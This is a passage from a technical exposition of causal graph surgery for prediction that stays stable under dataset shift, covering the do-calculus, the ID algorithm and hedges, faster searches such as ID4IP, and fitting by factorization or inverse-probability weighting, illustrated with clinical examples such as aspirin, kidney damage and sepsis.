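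In a larger graph, many different predictors satisfy Proposition 1, because the modeler can condition on any subset of the features whose mechanisms do not shift. Using all of them would seem best, but that distribution may be impossible to compute from the data when one that uses fewer features is not. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore try every subset. Their search, Algorithm 2 in the paper, takes each subset Z of the recorded variables other than Y and M, and does the following:

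1. If Y is not mutable, form the distribution P(Y | Z, do(M)).
2. Look for variables in Z for which observing the value and setting it would give the same distribution of Y, and move them into the intervention. This turns the problem into one about a joint distribution, which the ID algorithm can handle.
3. Run the ID algorithm. If it finds a formula in terms of the source distribution, rescale the formula so that it sums to one over Y, and measure its error on held-out source data. If not, discard this candidate.
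4. Repeat the process with Y added to the intervention, provided that some effect of Y remains in the formula to carry information about it.

The algorithm returns the candidate with the lowest error, or reports failure if there are no candidates. Step 4 is required when Y is mutable. It can also help when Y is not mutable, because intervening on Y removes arrows and hidden confounders, and the ID algorithm can sometimes solve the smaller graph.

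In the aspirin graph, M contains only aspirin, so Z is either empty or contains chest pain. An empty Z gives P(Y | do(A)), which equals P(Y) because aspirin does not affect cancer. Including chest pain gives P(Y) P(C | Y, A), and adding Y to the intervention gives the rescaled P(C | Y, A). The algorithm returns P(Y) P(C | Y, A) because its Brier score at the source hospital is the lowest, at 0.140, compared with 0.1875 for P(Y) and 0.173 for the rescaled P(C | Y, A).

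All the candidates are stable, so using source data to choose among them cannot bring back a dependence on prescribing. But the candidate that performs best on the source data may not have the smallest worst-case risk.

The 2019 paper proves that the search is sound, meaning that everything it returns is stable, and complete, meaning that if it fails, no stable predictor of this form exists. Lee and colleagues found that the completeness proof doesn't match the printed algorithm. The proof assumes that the search covers interventions on every set that includes M, but the printed algorithm starts from M and adds other variables only in steps 2 and 4. Lee and colleagues treat the wider search as the intended one, and anyone who implements the algorithm should probably do the same.

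Either version is slow. With 20 features, the printed loop examines 1,048,576 subsets, most of them twice, and each may require a run of the ID algorithm. Lee and colleagues developed a faster method that uses the graph's structure to find distributions that are certain to be computable, then adds features greedily, one at a time. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. The method finds at least one stable predictor if one exists, though not necessarily the most accurate.

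In tests on random graphs with 32 recorded variables, the exhaustive search found no predictor in the first 100 seconds. On a benchmark network of 37 variables with a limit of 120 seconds, the faster method reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.83, against 0.57 for the exhaustive search. On a network of 11 variables, both scored 0.80. However, the faster method does not consider interventions on the target, so it fails under target shift, where the original algorithm may still find a predictor.

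### Every stable feature set is a special case

Graph surgery can find any solution that feature selection can. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that if a set of features is stable, the conditional distribution of Y given that set equals some interventional distribution of the form P(Y | W, do(M)), where W contains the set's non-mutable features. In the proof, they handle the mutable variables inside the stable set separately from those outside it.

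Take a mutable variable inside the set, such as aspirin when the data record smoking and the model uses smoking, aspirin and chest pain. Observing aspirin could differ from setting it only if an open path entered aspirin through one of its causes and led to Y. Such a path would meet the arrow from S at aspirin and form a collider there. Since the model conditions on aspirin, S would then be connected to Y, and the set would not be stable. So no such path exists, and

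P(Y | K, A, C) = P(Y | K, C, do(A))

Setting a mutable variable that the stable set leaves out, such as aspirin when the set is empty, does not change the prediction. If it did, an open path would lead from that variable to Y, S could reach Y along the same path, and again the set would not be stable. In the aspirin example, P(Y) = P(Y | do(A)).

The converse fails, which means that surgery solves strictly more problems. The 2019 paper uses the aspirin graph to show this, but that example proves slightly less than it needs to, because the empty set is stable there. Surgery gives a better predictor than the base rate in that graph but not the only stable one. The front-door graph settles the matter, since it has no stable feature set at all. Surgery gives

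P(Y | Z, do(M)) = Σ_m P(Y | m, Z) P(m)

In the kidney example, M is the prescription and Z is the level of the drug in the blood. For a patient with a high level at the source hospital, the risk of kidney damage is 0.52 with a prescription and 0.28 without one. Half of the patients have a prescription, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.40. At the second hospital the two risks are swapped, so the result is still 0.40. For a low level, the formula gives 0.20 at both hospitals. The terms in the sum are unstable, but their changes cancel because the sum weights frail and other patients by their shares of the whole population.

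Surgery can also be wasteful. The intervention removes every influence on a mutable variable, including influences that never change. Subbaswamy and colleagues illustrate this with the graph from their 2022 paper in which Y affects X through a shifting mechanism and both affect Z. Surgery improves on the stable conditional distribution, P(Y | V), with

P(Y | V, Z, do(X)) ∝ P(Y | V) P(Z | X, Y)

which recovers the information in Z. But in this graph X and Y also share a hidden confounder whose influence is the same everywhere. X could have provided stable evidence about Y through that route, and do(X) deletes it along with the arrow that shifts.

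## Checking whether the interventional distribution can be computed from the data

Graph surgery predicts with an interventional distribution, in which someone has set the mutable variables, but the training data come from a hospital where nobody set them. The graph determines whether the interventional distribution can be computed from such data.

In a version of the kidney example, nobody measures the drug's level in the blood. The drug may harm the kidneys (M → Y), and unrecorded frailty affects both prescribing and the kidneys (M ↔ Y). At the source hospital, 49.4% of patients with a prescription have kidney damage, compared with 15.4% of patients without one. If the drug causes the whole difference, P(Y=1 | do(M=1)) is 0.494. If frailty causes all of it, the drug is harmless and the probability is 0.324, the rate among all patients. The true value in this invented example is 0.38. All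 three values are consistent with the same records and the same graph, so more records of this kind would not help to choose between them.

In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) defines a quantity as identifiable if it is the same in any two causal models that share the graph and the observed distribution. Here P(Y | do(M)) is not identifiable.

### The three rules of do-calculus

Pearl developed the do-calculus in 1995 to settle such questions. Each of its three rules replaces one probability containing do(.) with another, provided that a certain d-separation holds after some arrows are deleted from the graph. In the rules below, X stands for variables that have already been set, W for other observed variables, and V for the variables the rule is about. Deleting the arrows into a variable also deletes its two-headed edges, since these have an arrowhead at each end.

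Rule 1 drops an observation:

P(Y | do(X), V, W) = P(Y | do(X), W)

Rule 1 of do-calculus applies if X and W d-separate Y from V in the graph without the arrows into X. Stability is the special case in which V is a selection variable S. The rule then implies that the prediction is the same whichever environment the patient comes from.

Rule 2 exchanges setting a variable for observing it:

P(Y | do(X), do(V), W) = P(Y | do(X), V, W)

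The rule applies if X and W d-separate Y from V in the graph after the arrows into X and out of V are deleted. Deleting the arrows out of V leaves only the paths that could associate V with Y without V influencing Y. If X and W block all of these paths, any remaining association comes from V's influence on Y, so observing V gives the same distribution of Y as setting it. In the aspirin example, this condition holds for aspirin once the data include smoking.

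Rule 3 drops an intervention:

P(Y | do(X), do(V), W) = P(Y | do(X), W)

The rule for removing do(V) applies if X and W d-separate Y from V in the graph without the arrows into X or V. For example, P(Y | do(A)) = P(Y) in the aspirin graph, because aspirin does not cause cancer. However, if a member of V is an ancestor of W in the graph without the arrows into X, its incoming arrows have to stay.

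A harmless drug shows why the exception is necessary. Suppose that doctors prescribe it mainly to frail patients, and that it changes nothing except its own level in the blood. In ordinary records, a high level is evidence of frailty and therefore of kidney damage. If someone set the prescription for every patient, the level would no longer be evidence of frailty. An analyst who uses the blood level therefore can't ignore the intervention, even though the drug has no effect on the kidneys.

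To identify a quantity, the analyst applies the rules until no do(.) remains. The resulting formula contains only ordinary probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from the training data.

### Deriving the front-door predictor

Now suppose that the hospital measures the blood level, Z, and that the drug harms the kidneys only through it. This gives the front-door graph, M → Z → Y with M ↔ Y, which has no stable feature set. The derivation of the surgery predictor takes four steps:

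P(Y | do(M), Z)

= P(Y | do(M), do(Z))

= P(Y | do(Z))

= Σ_m P(Y | m, do(Z)) P(m | do(Z))

= Σ_m P(Y | m, Z) P(m)

The first equality uses rule 2 to replace observing Z with setting it. Removing the arrows into M and out of Z leaves only the edge M → Z, so nothing connects Z to Y and the replacement is valid.

The next line follows from rule 3, with Z as the variable already set. Without the arrows into Z and M, only Z → Y remains, so once someone has set the blood level, also setting the prescription makes no difference to the kidneys.

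The third equality uses the law of total probability to split the patients by prescription. The letter m ranges over both possible prescriptions and does not stand for the patient's own.

The last line removes do(Z) from both factors. Rule 2 applies to P(Y | m, do(Z)) because the only other route between Z and Y is Z ← M ↔ Y, and conditioning on M blocks it. Rule 3 applies to P(m | do(Z)) because the blood level does not affect the earlier decision to prescribe.

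The formula is stable even though a change in prescribing can alter both of its factors. To see why, write U for frailty. A patient's blood level says nothing more about frailty once the prescription is known, so

P(Y | m, Z) = Σ_u P(Y | Z, u) P(u | m)

Multiplying by P(m) and summing over m turns P(u | m) into P(u):

Σ_m P(Y | m, Z) P(m) = Σ_u P(Y | Z, u) P(u)

The right-hand side contains the effect of the blood level on the kidneys and the share of frail patients, but not the prescribing policy.

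At the source hospital, the formula gave 0.40 for a high blood level, from risks of 0.52 with a prescription and 0.28 without. Suppose that a third hospital prescribes the drug to 90% of frail patients and 50% of the others, so that 70% of all patients have a prescription. The risks there are 0.457 with a prescription and 0.267 without. The formula still gives 0.7 × 0.457 + 0.3 × 0.267 = 0.40, although all its inputs have changed.

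The two factors have to come from the same hospital. A developer who kept the source model of P(Y | M, Z) and updated only the prescription rate, because it is easy to find out, would get 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.448, which is wrong at both hospitals.

### From a conditional query to an unconditional one

The do-calculus has no procedure for choosing which rule to apply next, so an analyst who fails to derive an answer might only have missed the right sequence. The ID algorithm (short for "identification") provides a fixed procedure, but it works on distributions without conditioning, such as P(Y, Z | do(M)), and a predictor almost always conditions on something.

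P(Y | do(M), Z) can be identifiable even when P(Y, Z | do(M)) is not, so the obvious method of finding P(Y, Z | do(M)) and dividing it by its sum over Y can fail needlessly. Suppose that frailty affects how quickly patients clear the drug, but not their kidneys directly, so that the graph is M → Z → Y with M ↔ Z. Then P(Y, Z | do(M)) is not identifiable, because we can't tell from the data how much of the difference in blood levels is due to the drug. But the model takes the blood level as an input, so the causes of that level don't matter here, and P(Y | do(M), Z) equals P(Y | Z).

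*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives a procedure that avoids this problem. It uses rule 2 to turn as many observed variables as possible into set variables, then moves the remaining observed variables to the left of the bar, next to Y. In the example just given, Z becomes a set variable and the query becomes P(Y | do(M), do(Z)). In the aspirin graph, chest pain is an effect of the target, so rule 2 does not apply and the query becomes P(Y, C | do(A)). Dividing the resulting expression by its sum over Y gives the predictor.

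They prove that the order of the exchanges does not matter, and that the final query is identifiable exactly when the original one is. They also show that Jin Tian's earlier algorithm for conditional queries, from 2004, sometimes returns a formula for a distribution that is not identifiable.

Adding a feature can also make the interventional distribution unidentifiable. If the last arrow in the example points the other way, giving M → Z ← Y with M ↔ Z, then P(Y | do(M)) is the base rate P(Y), but P(Y | do(M), Z) is not identifiable, because using Z as evidence about Y requires knowing how M affects Z.

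### The ID algorithm

The algorithm relies on c-components ("confounded components"). Two recorded variables belong to the same c-component if a chain of two-headed edges connects them. A variable without two-headed edges is a c-component of its own. The front-door graph has two c-components, {M, Y} and {Z}.

Several versions of the algorithm exist. The one that Subbaswamy and colleagues print in their appendix works as follows:

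1. Delete the intervened variables from the graph and keep only the outcomes and their remaining ancestors. Other variables have no bearing on the answer.
2. Split the variables that are left into c-components.
3. For each of these c-components, go back to the full set of recorded variables and remove the variables outside the component, one at a time. The algorithm may remove a variable B if none of B's children is in the same c-component as B, judged by the graph of the variables not yet removed.
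4. If only the component remains, its distribution is identifiable. If the algorithm gets stuck before that, report failure.
5. Multiply the results for all the components and sum over every variable that is not an outcome.

To remove a variable is to intervene on it. Write Q[V] for the distribution of the remaining variables V when someone has set all the others. Q[V] is a product with one factor for each c-component. If C is the c-component of B, removing B gives

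Q[V without B] = (Q[V] / Q[C]) × Σ_B Q[C]

The formula replaces the factor that contains B with the same factor summed over B. This is valid because B's children are all outside C, in other factors where B's value stays constant.

For the front-door query P(Y | do(M), do(Z)), the first step leaves only Y, so the algorithm has to remove Z and M. It can remove Z, because Z's only child is Y, which is in a different c-component. The factor for Z is P(Z | M), which sums to one over Z, so

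Q[M, Y] = P(M) P(Y | M, Z)

M then has no children among the remaining variables. Summing over M to remove it gives Σ_m P(Y | m, Z) P(m), the formula that took four steps to derive with do-calculus.

The algorithm never has to undo a step. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, explains why for a closely related version. In that version, each step only deletes edges, and deleting an edge cannot make another variable harder to remove. A single check is therefore fast. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026), in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, show that a recursive version takes at most 3 + k(n + 1) calls for an identifiable query on n variables, where k is the number of c-components in the second step. With 20 variables, that is at most 402 calls.

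The formulas can be harder to manage than the search for them. Lodato and colleagues show how repeated removals produce ratios of sums nested inside other sums, and they give a graphical test for when a different ordering of the variables avoids a sum in a denominator. Few people work through these steps by hand, and *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) describes software for both the unconditional and the conditional algorithm.

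### Hedges

Without the blood level, the kidney graph is M → Y with M ↔ Y, and the algorithm fails immediately. It has to remove M to isolate Y, but it can't because M's child Y is in the same c-component as M.

Shpitser and Pearl prove that such failures are real by constructing two models that produce the same observational data but respond differently to an intervention. For this graph, let a hidden fair coin U decide M, so that M = U. In the first model, Y is 1 if M and U differ and 0 if they are equal. In the second, Y is always 0. Both models produce records in which M is 0 or 1 equally often and Y is always 0. If we set M to 1 for everybody, M and U differ half of the time, so Y is 1 with probability 0.5 in the first model but is still always 0 in the second.

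The general obstacle is called a hedge. It consists of two sets of variables, a larger set F and a smaller set F′ inside it, with these properties:

- Two-headed edges connect all the members of F, and likewise all the members of F′.
- Within each set, arrows lead from every member to the same group of end points, the roots.
- F contains an intervened variable and F′ does not.
- The roots are outcomes, or ancestors of outcomes along routes that avoid the intervened variables.

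In the kidney graph, F is {M, Y}, F′ is {Y} and the only root is Y. The algorithm must compute the distribution of F′ under the intervention, but it fails at F because hidden confounding links the intervened variable to its own effects.

Shpitser and Pearl incorrectly stated in their published criterion that a distribution is identifiable if and only if there is no hedge for it or for any query that intervenes on only some of the same variables. Shpitser's 2023 note gives a counterexample in which intervening on one variable gives an unidentifiable distribution, but also intervening on a second variable gives an identifiable one. The correct condition is that there is no hedge for the query itself, and the algorithm was already correct.

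### Setting more variables than necessary

The correction matters for graph surgery because it means that an unnecessary intervention can make a predictor computable from the data when it otherwise would not be. Suppose a triage score W determines which ward B a patient goes to, and the ward and a drug M both affect the outcome Y. One unrecorded cause affects both W and the prescription of M, and another affects both W and Y. The arrows are W → B → Y and M → Y, with W ↔ M and W ↔ Y. Only prescribing differs between hospitals, so S points at M.

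This graph has no stable feature set, and P(Y | do(M)) is not identifiable, because {M, W, Y} and {W, Y} form a hedge. The triage score belongs to the hedge because it affects the outcome through the ward. If someone sets the ward as well, the score no longer affects the outcome and the algorithm can sum over it. The result is

P(Y | do(M), do(B)) = Σ_w P(Y | w, B, M) P(w | M)

This predictor is stable because it intervenes on every mutable variable, and it uses both the drug and the ward. The search in the 2019 paper, as printed, would miss it because that search intervenes on B only if rule 2 permits the exchange. The exchange requires the model to observe W, which reintroduces the hedge. The wider search, over every set of interventions that includes M, finds the predictor.

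Intervening on the target, which is also part of the 2019 search, can have a similar effect. Suppose we add a blood test C to the kidney graph where identification failed, with Y → C, and the test result depends only on whether the patient has kidney damage. Neither P(Y | do(M)) nor P(Y | do(M), C) is identifiable, but P(C | do(M), do(Y)) is, and it equals P(C | Y). Setting Y deletes its two-headed edge to M, and the query then concerns only how the test responds to kidney damage, which hidden frailty does not distort.

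If the test is abnormal in 90% of patients with kidney damage and 10% of those without it, the rescaled predictor puts the probability of kidney damage given an abnormal test at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. As with target shift, this calculation doesn't use the base rate. At the source hospital, where 32.4% of patients have kidney damage, the true probability given an abnormal test is 0.81.

If a hidden confounder also affects Y and C, then Y and C are related in the same way as M and Y, and no interventional predictor is identifiable.

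### What a failure proves

The ID algorithm is sound, so any formula it returns is correct for every model with the given graph. It is also complete, so whenever it fails, two models exist that share the graph and the observed distribution but give different answers to the query. The do-calculus is also sound and complete. Pearl had conjectured that its three rules were sufficient, and Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* and *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) independently proved it.

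These proofs assume a single table that records all the variables for the same patients. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) give what they believe is the first formal definition of completeness for the do-calculus. They confirm the earlier results but show that completeness fails for arbitrary collections of distributions. In their counterexample, three tables each cover a different pair of variables. Together with the graph, the tables determine the joint distribution of a further pair, but no sequence of the rules derives it. If a developer's lab results and prescriptions come from separate datasets with no patients in common, a failed derivation therefore doesn't prove that the interventional distribution can't be computed from the data.

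If graph surgery's wide search, which includes interventions on the target, fails with a single table, the source data and the graph alone cannot determine any stable interventional predictor. A larger sample or a more flexible model would not change this.

But the result concerns only what follows from the graph. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, or about how much they can shift, may allow better predictors. For example, suppose that a shortage of the drug reduces prescriptions from 60% of patients to 40% and has no other effect on the kidneys. The ID algorithm still fails, because M and Y are in the same c-component. Suppose also that Y is a numerical damage score, and that a prescription adds the same amount to every patient's score. If the average score falls from 5.0 to 4.4 during the shortage, the effect of a prescription is 0.6 / 0.2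 = 3 points. This effect and the overall averages determine the expected score under do(M).

Measuring a new variable can also make the effect identifiable. For example, measuring the blood level turned the kidney graph into the front-door graph, in which surgery works. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) automates the search for such variables. Its algorithm looks for a part of the graph where modeling the mechanism in more detail would break every hedge, then runs the ID algorithm to confirm that the effect has become identifiable.

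Knowing that one variable influences another only in some cases can also help us compute the interventional distribution, but an ordinary causal graph cannot express this. In *Causal Inference amid Missingness-Specific Independencies and Mechanism Shifts*, de Aguas, Henckel and colleagues (2025) study cases in which a missing value changes how people act. In their example of ADHD medication among Norwegian schoolchildren, a child's earlier test score may influence the decision to medicate, but only if the child took the test. They point out that the do-calculus can miss identifiable effects in graphs with such conditional influences.

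These results concern average treatment effects, but the warning about graphs also applies to prediction. If doctors make different treatment decisions when a test result is missing, then whether the result is missing is a cause of treatment, and the graph should include it.

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) studies prediction when the rate of missing data changes between environments. At one regional healthcare provider, only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination on record, and a change in clerical practice could alter that share without any change in the patients. The paper shows that if the data mark which values are missing, the problem is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the features changes but their relationship to the target does not. If a missing entry looks the same as "not vaccinated", this no longer holds, and the paper's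 method needs unlabeled data from the new environment. Graph surgery would not help much here, because the vaccination record is mutable and has no effect on the patient's health, so intervening on it removes all its predictive information.

### A faster search

Each run of the ID algorithm takes little computation, but the wide search needs a very large number of runs. With 20 recorded variables, including the target and one mutable variable, each of the other 18 can be set, observed or left out. That makes 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, candidates before counting interventions on the target. Lee and colleagues' upper bound on the running time quadruples with every added feature.

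The surgery method first tests whether any predictor exists. The test finds the largest set of variables that contains Y and meets two conditions, using only the edges inside the set: every member is Y or an ancestor of Y, and two-headed edges connect all the members. This is the maximum ancestral confounded set of Y. If a selection variable points at any member, no surgery predictor exists, leaving aside interventions on the target.

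The model has no safe way to treat that member. Intervening on it creates a hedge, which makes the interventional distribution unidentifiable. Without an intervention, an inducing path connects the selection variable to Y, so conditioning on other variables cannot separate them.

In the kidney graph without the blood level, the set is {M, Y}. S points at M, so there is no predictor. In the front-door graph, the set contains only Y, because M reaches Y only through Z and no two-headed edge connects Z to the others. The set also contains only Y in the triage graph. Intervening on the parents of the set gives a predictor in both of these graphs. The parent in the front-door graph is Z, which gives P(Y | do(Z)), and the parents in the triage graph are M and B.

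Lee and colleagues' algorithm, ID4IP, builds on this result:

1. Find the set for Y. If a selection variable points at it, report failure.
2. Intervene on the parents of the set, and choose features from inside the set to condition on.
3. Find the corresponding sets for Y's children. Leave out any that a selection variable points at, and use the others to build a predictor that also draws on effects of Y.
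4. Do the same with variables that share a hidden confounder with Y and that the earlier steps have not covered.
5. Return the predictor with the lowest error on held-out source data.

Since every candidate is certain to be identifiable, the algorithm runs ID only to obtain formulas and never on a query that fails.

Lee and colleagues compared ID4IP with an exhaustive search and a logistic regression on two benchmark networks. The smaller one, Sachs, describes signaling molecules in human immune cells. They trained on cells with one level of the protein Raf and tested on cells with another. The larger one, Alarm, simulates the monitoring of a patient. Its target was blood pressure, and they hid some of its variables to create confounding. ID4IP tied with the exhaustive search on Sachs and beat it on Alarm. The logistic regression scored far below ID4IP on both, with an F1 score of 0.53 on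 Sachs and 0.52 on Alarm.

The logistic regression was not a strong baseline, since it used only three features on Sachs and five on Alarm. The gap between the two searches on Alarm is mainly due to the time limit, at which the exhaustive search had to return the best predictor it had found. Given enough time, it would consider every candidate that ID4IP considers and many more.

Lee and colleagues leave open how far ID4IP's greedy choices can fall short of the best predictor. ID4IP can also miss a predictor that exists, because it never intervenes on the target. On the kidney graph with the blood test, it would report that no predictor exists, although P(C | Y) is available. When ID4IP reports failure, a modeler should still check whether the effects of the target give an identifiable predictor.

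## Fitting the interventional predictor

The ID algorithm returns a formula, such as P(Y) P(C | Y, A) for the aspirin graph, which the developer still has to turn into a trained model. The developer can estimate each factor separately and combine the estimates, or give some training patients more weight than others and then train an ordinary classifier. With unlimited data and correct models, the two methods give the same predictions, but they go wrong in different ways.

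### Fitting each factor

In the aspirin example, the base rate P(Y) is the share of patients with cancer. The other factor, P(C | Y, A), requires a model that predicts chest pain from cancer and aspirin, the reverse of the usual direction. For a new patient, Bayes' rule combines the model's output with the base rate, as in the earlier calculation. Each factor can use any kind of model, because the ID algorithm does not require the mechanisms to have a particular form.

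The front-door formula, Σ_m P(Y | m, Z) P(m), requires an average instead. The developer fits a model of kidney damage given the prescription and the blood level, then averages its predictions over both prescriptions. If M were a dose with many possible values, the sum could have too many terms to compute exactly. Developers usually solve this with Monte Carlo estimation, averaging the predictions for randomly drawn doses. These doses can be drawn from the training records, so the developer doesn't need to model P(M).

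Subbaswamy and colleagues used this approach in 2019 to predict bicycle rentals from the weather. Their formula averages over the temperatures that are likely at the observed humidity and wind speed. They fitted a linear model with Gaussian noise for each factor and approximated the average with 10,000 random draws.

An error in any factor carries over to the prediction. Suppose that a nurse and a doctor both record chest pain and always agree. A model that treats the two entries as independent symptoms counts the same evidence twice. For a patient with aspirin and chest pain, it gives

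(0.25 × 0.6²) / (0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.1²) = 0.923

instead of 0.667. The problem is worse if the feature is an X-ray image, because the factor P(image | pneumonia, style) then describes every pixel, although few of them matter for the diagnosis.

### Weighting the training cases

The alternative is to leave the symptoms alone and model only how the mutable variable arises. Each training patient gets a weight of one over the probability of that patient's aspirin status, given whether the patient has cancer. At the source hospital, 68% of patients with cancer take aspirin and 44% of those without it. For 1,000 patients, the weights are as follows:

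| Group | Patients | Probability of this aspirin status | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, aspirin | 170 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 250 |
| Cancer, no aspirin | 80 | 0.32 | 3.13 | 250 |
| No cancer, aspirin | 330 | 0.44 | 2.27 | 750 |
| No cancer, no aspirin | 420 | 0.56 | 1.79 | 750 |

In the weighted data, a quarter of the patients have cancer whether or not they take aspirin. Among the patients with both aspirin and chest pain, 102 have cancer and 33 do not, which gives the unstable estimate of 0.756. Weighting changes these counts to 102 / 0.68 = 150 and 33 / 0.44 = 75, which gives the surgery estimate of 150 / 225 = 0.667. A classifier trained on the weighted records learns this estimate without a model of chest pain.

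This works because intervening on a mutable variable gives the same predictions as ordinary conditioning in an environment where the variable is uniformly distributed and independent of its causes (Subbaswamy et al., 2022, Proposition 6). In the proof, the intervention deletes the variable's factor from the factorization. If the variable has k possible values, the remaining product sums to k. Dividing by k makes it sum to 1, and is the same as replacing the deleted factor with the constant 1/k. In the aspirin example, this environment is a hospital that decides by coin toss whether each patient gets aspirin. The environment need not exist, because the weights imitate it with source data. A continuous variable must have a bounded range, because there is no uniform distribution over an infinite one. Putting another mechanism in the numerator of the weight imitates a different hospital, and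 Subbaswamy and colleagues use this to train against the worst environment.

*Mechanism Learning* (2024), which uses similar weights to resample training data, points out that the distribution of the intervened variable is a free choice, so it need not be uniform. For example, multiplying each patient's weight by the overall probability of that patient's aspirin status keeps the share of aspirin users unchanged. This factor depends only on aspirin, so it cancels if the classifier takes aspirin as an input. Otherwise, the estimate for a patient with chest pain depends on the share of aspirin users in the imitated hospital, and ranges from 0.5 if nobody gets aspirin to 0.667 if everybody does.

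The weights depend on whether each patient has cancer, so computing them requires the label. The training data includes this diagnosis. Prediction does not use the weights, so the classifier needs only the new patient's aspirin status and symptoms.

Under target shift, each patient's weight is one over the joint probability of their cancer status and aspirin status. The 102 and 33 patients then count as 102 / 0.17 = 600 and 33 / 0.33 = 100, which gives 600 / 700 = 0.857, the same as the earlier rescaled figure.

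Subbaswamy and colleagues used weighting to train a model of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 278,947 emergency department visits. The mutable variable was whether staff ordered a lactate test. The researchers fitted a logistic regression for the order given sepsis, age and gender, then trained the main model on all the features with the inverse probabilities as weights. For learning methods that do not accept weights, *Causal bootstrapping* (2019) proposes drawing a new dataset from the old one in proportion to the weights. Any standard predictor can then train on the new dataset.

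### Weights under hidden confounding

If there are no hidden confounders, the weight is 1/P(M | parents of M), where M is the mutable variable. In the aspirin graph, M's parent is smoking, which nobody recorded, so the weight has to condition on other variables. The appendix to the 2022 paper gives a rule for choosing them. The rule starts with an order in which causes precede effects and keeps only the variables up to and including M. The weight then conditions on the other members of M's c-component among those variables, and on the parents of all the c-component's members. With the order Y, A, C, the c-component is {Y, A} and the weight is 1/P(A | Y).

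The order A, Y, C is also valid because aspirin does not cause cancer, but it gives a weight of 1/P(A). This weight depends only on an input to the classifier, so it does not change the conditional distribution, and the model learns 0.756 again. Bhattacharya, Nabi and Shpitser (2020) avoid this in *Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables* by placing the intervened variable after every variable it does not affect.

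The front-door graph defeats the 2022 rule in any order. M comes first, so the weight is 1/P(M), and a model trained with it still learns the unstable P(Y | M, Z). The weights of Bhattacharya and colleagues also include the later members of M's c-component, here the target:

weight = Σ_m P(m) P(Y | m, Z) / (P(M) P(Y | M, Z))

In the kidney example, of every 100 patients at the source hospital with a prescription and a high blood level, 52 have kidney damage. The weights are 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.52) = 1.54 for those with damage and 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.48) = 2.5 for those without. The weighted numbers are 80 and 120, which give the stable risk of 80 / 200 = 0.40. But these weights are of little practical use for prediction because they already contain the front-door formula.

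*Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) gives a more convenient weight, the inverse of the probability of the intermediate variable given its causes. In the kidney example, this is 1/P(Z | M), and the model then predicts from the blood level alone. Of 1,000 patients, 450 have a prescription and a high level, and 234 of these have kidney damage. Another 50 have a high level without a prescription, and 14 of them have damage. The probability of a high level is 0.9 with a prescription and 0.1 without one. Dividing each group's counts by its probability gives 500 patients with 260 cases and 500 patients with 140 cases. The risk is (260 + 140) / 1,000 = 0.40, and the weights required no model of kidney damage.

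Weights like those Bhattacharya and colleagues derive exist if the mutable variable shares no c-component with any of its children. According to *Average Causal Effect Estimation in DAGs with Hidden Variables* (2024), the joint interventional distribution of all the other variables is identifiable if and only if this condition holds. A predictor that uses only some of the variables can be identifiable even when the condition fails, as in the triage example, but it needs a different formula.

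### Overlap and large weights

Weighting can only give more weight to patients who are in the data. If the source hospital never gives aspirin to patients with cancer, no choice of weights will let us estimate how aspirin affects their chest pain. Every relevant combination must occur often enough, a requirement called overlap. *Extended Wasserstein-GAN Approach to Causal Distribution Learning* (2026) states this requirement as a fixed upper limit on the weights.

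Near-violations are more common and harder to notice. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, and that a hospital orders a test for 90% of them and 1% of the others. The 98 tested patients without sepsis each get a weight of 100, so they make up 49% of the weighted data. A common measure of how much information the weighting loses is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 400, so the 10,000 records are roughly as informative as 400 unweighted ones. In the aspirin example, the effective sample size is about 950 for 1,000 records.

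Multiplying each tested patient's weight by the overall probability of being tested, and each untested patient's weight by the overall probability of not being tested, raises the effective sample size to about 8,300. Part of this gain is not real, because the model's estimates for tested patients without sepsis still depend on the same 98 people.

Another remedy is to reduce the most extreme weights. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) recommends this for estimating treatment effects because it lowers the variance. In graph surgery, it also brings back some of the influence of the hospital's policy. With full weights, 2% of the tested patients in the weighted data have sepsis, the same as in the whole population. The share is 9% if the developer caps the weights at 20, and 65% without weights.

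The weights are estimates. A flexible model may memorize who received aspirin and assign probabilities close to 1, which makes the weights useless. Cross-fitting prevents this by computing each patient's weight with a model trained on other patients. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) shows that small errors in the weights barely matter under some conditions, including that the model class contains the best predictor. This result is of little use here because surgery weights usually depend on the label, and errors in them change the relation that the classifier learns. If the estimate of P(A=1 | Y=1) is 0.60 instead of 0.68, the prediction for a patient with aspirin and chest pain rises from 0.667 to 0.694.

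### Choosing a route

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, compared the two approaches directly. In their problems, the relation between the label and a "nuisance" variable, such as the background of a photograph, changes between training and test data. One version of their method fits a model of the features given the label and the nuisance, and generates artificial training data in which label and nuisance are independent. The other version weights the real data to the same effect. These are the accuracies on test data in which the relation was reversed:

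| Task | Ordinary training | Generated data | Weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numerical features | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Colored digits | 10% | 68% | 75% |
| Water birds and land birds | 66% | about chance | 83% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 37% | 41% | 61% |

The approaches tied on two numerical features, which are easy to model, and weighting did better on every image task. Puli and colleagues suspect that the generated bird photographs failed because the training set was small, with 3,510 photographs. Even the weighted X-ray model was only 11 points better than guessing. The comparison is not a pure test of graph surgery, because a surgery predictor takes the mutable variable as an input, whereas their final models leave out the nuisance variable and need an extra training step to remove its influence.

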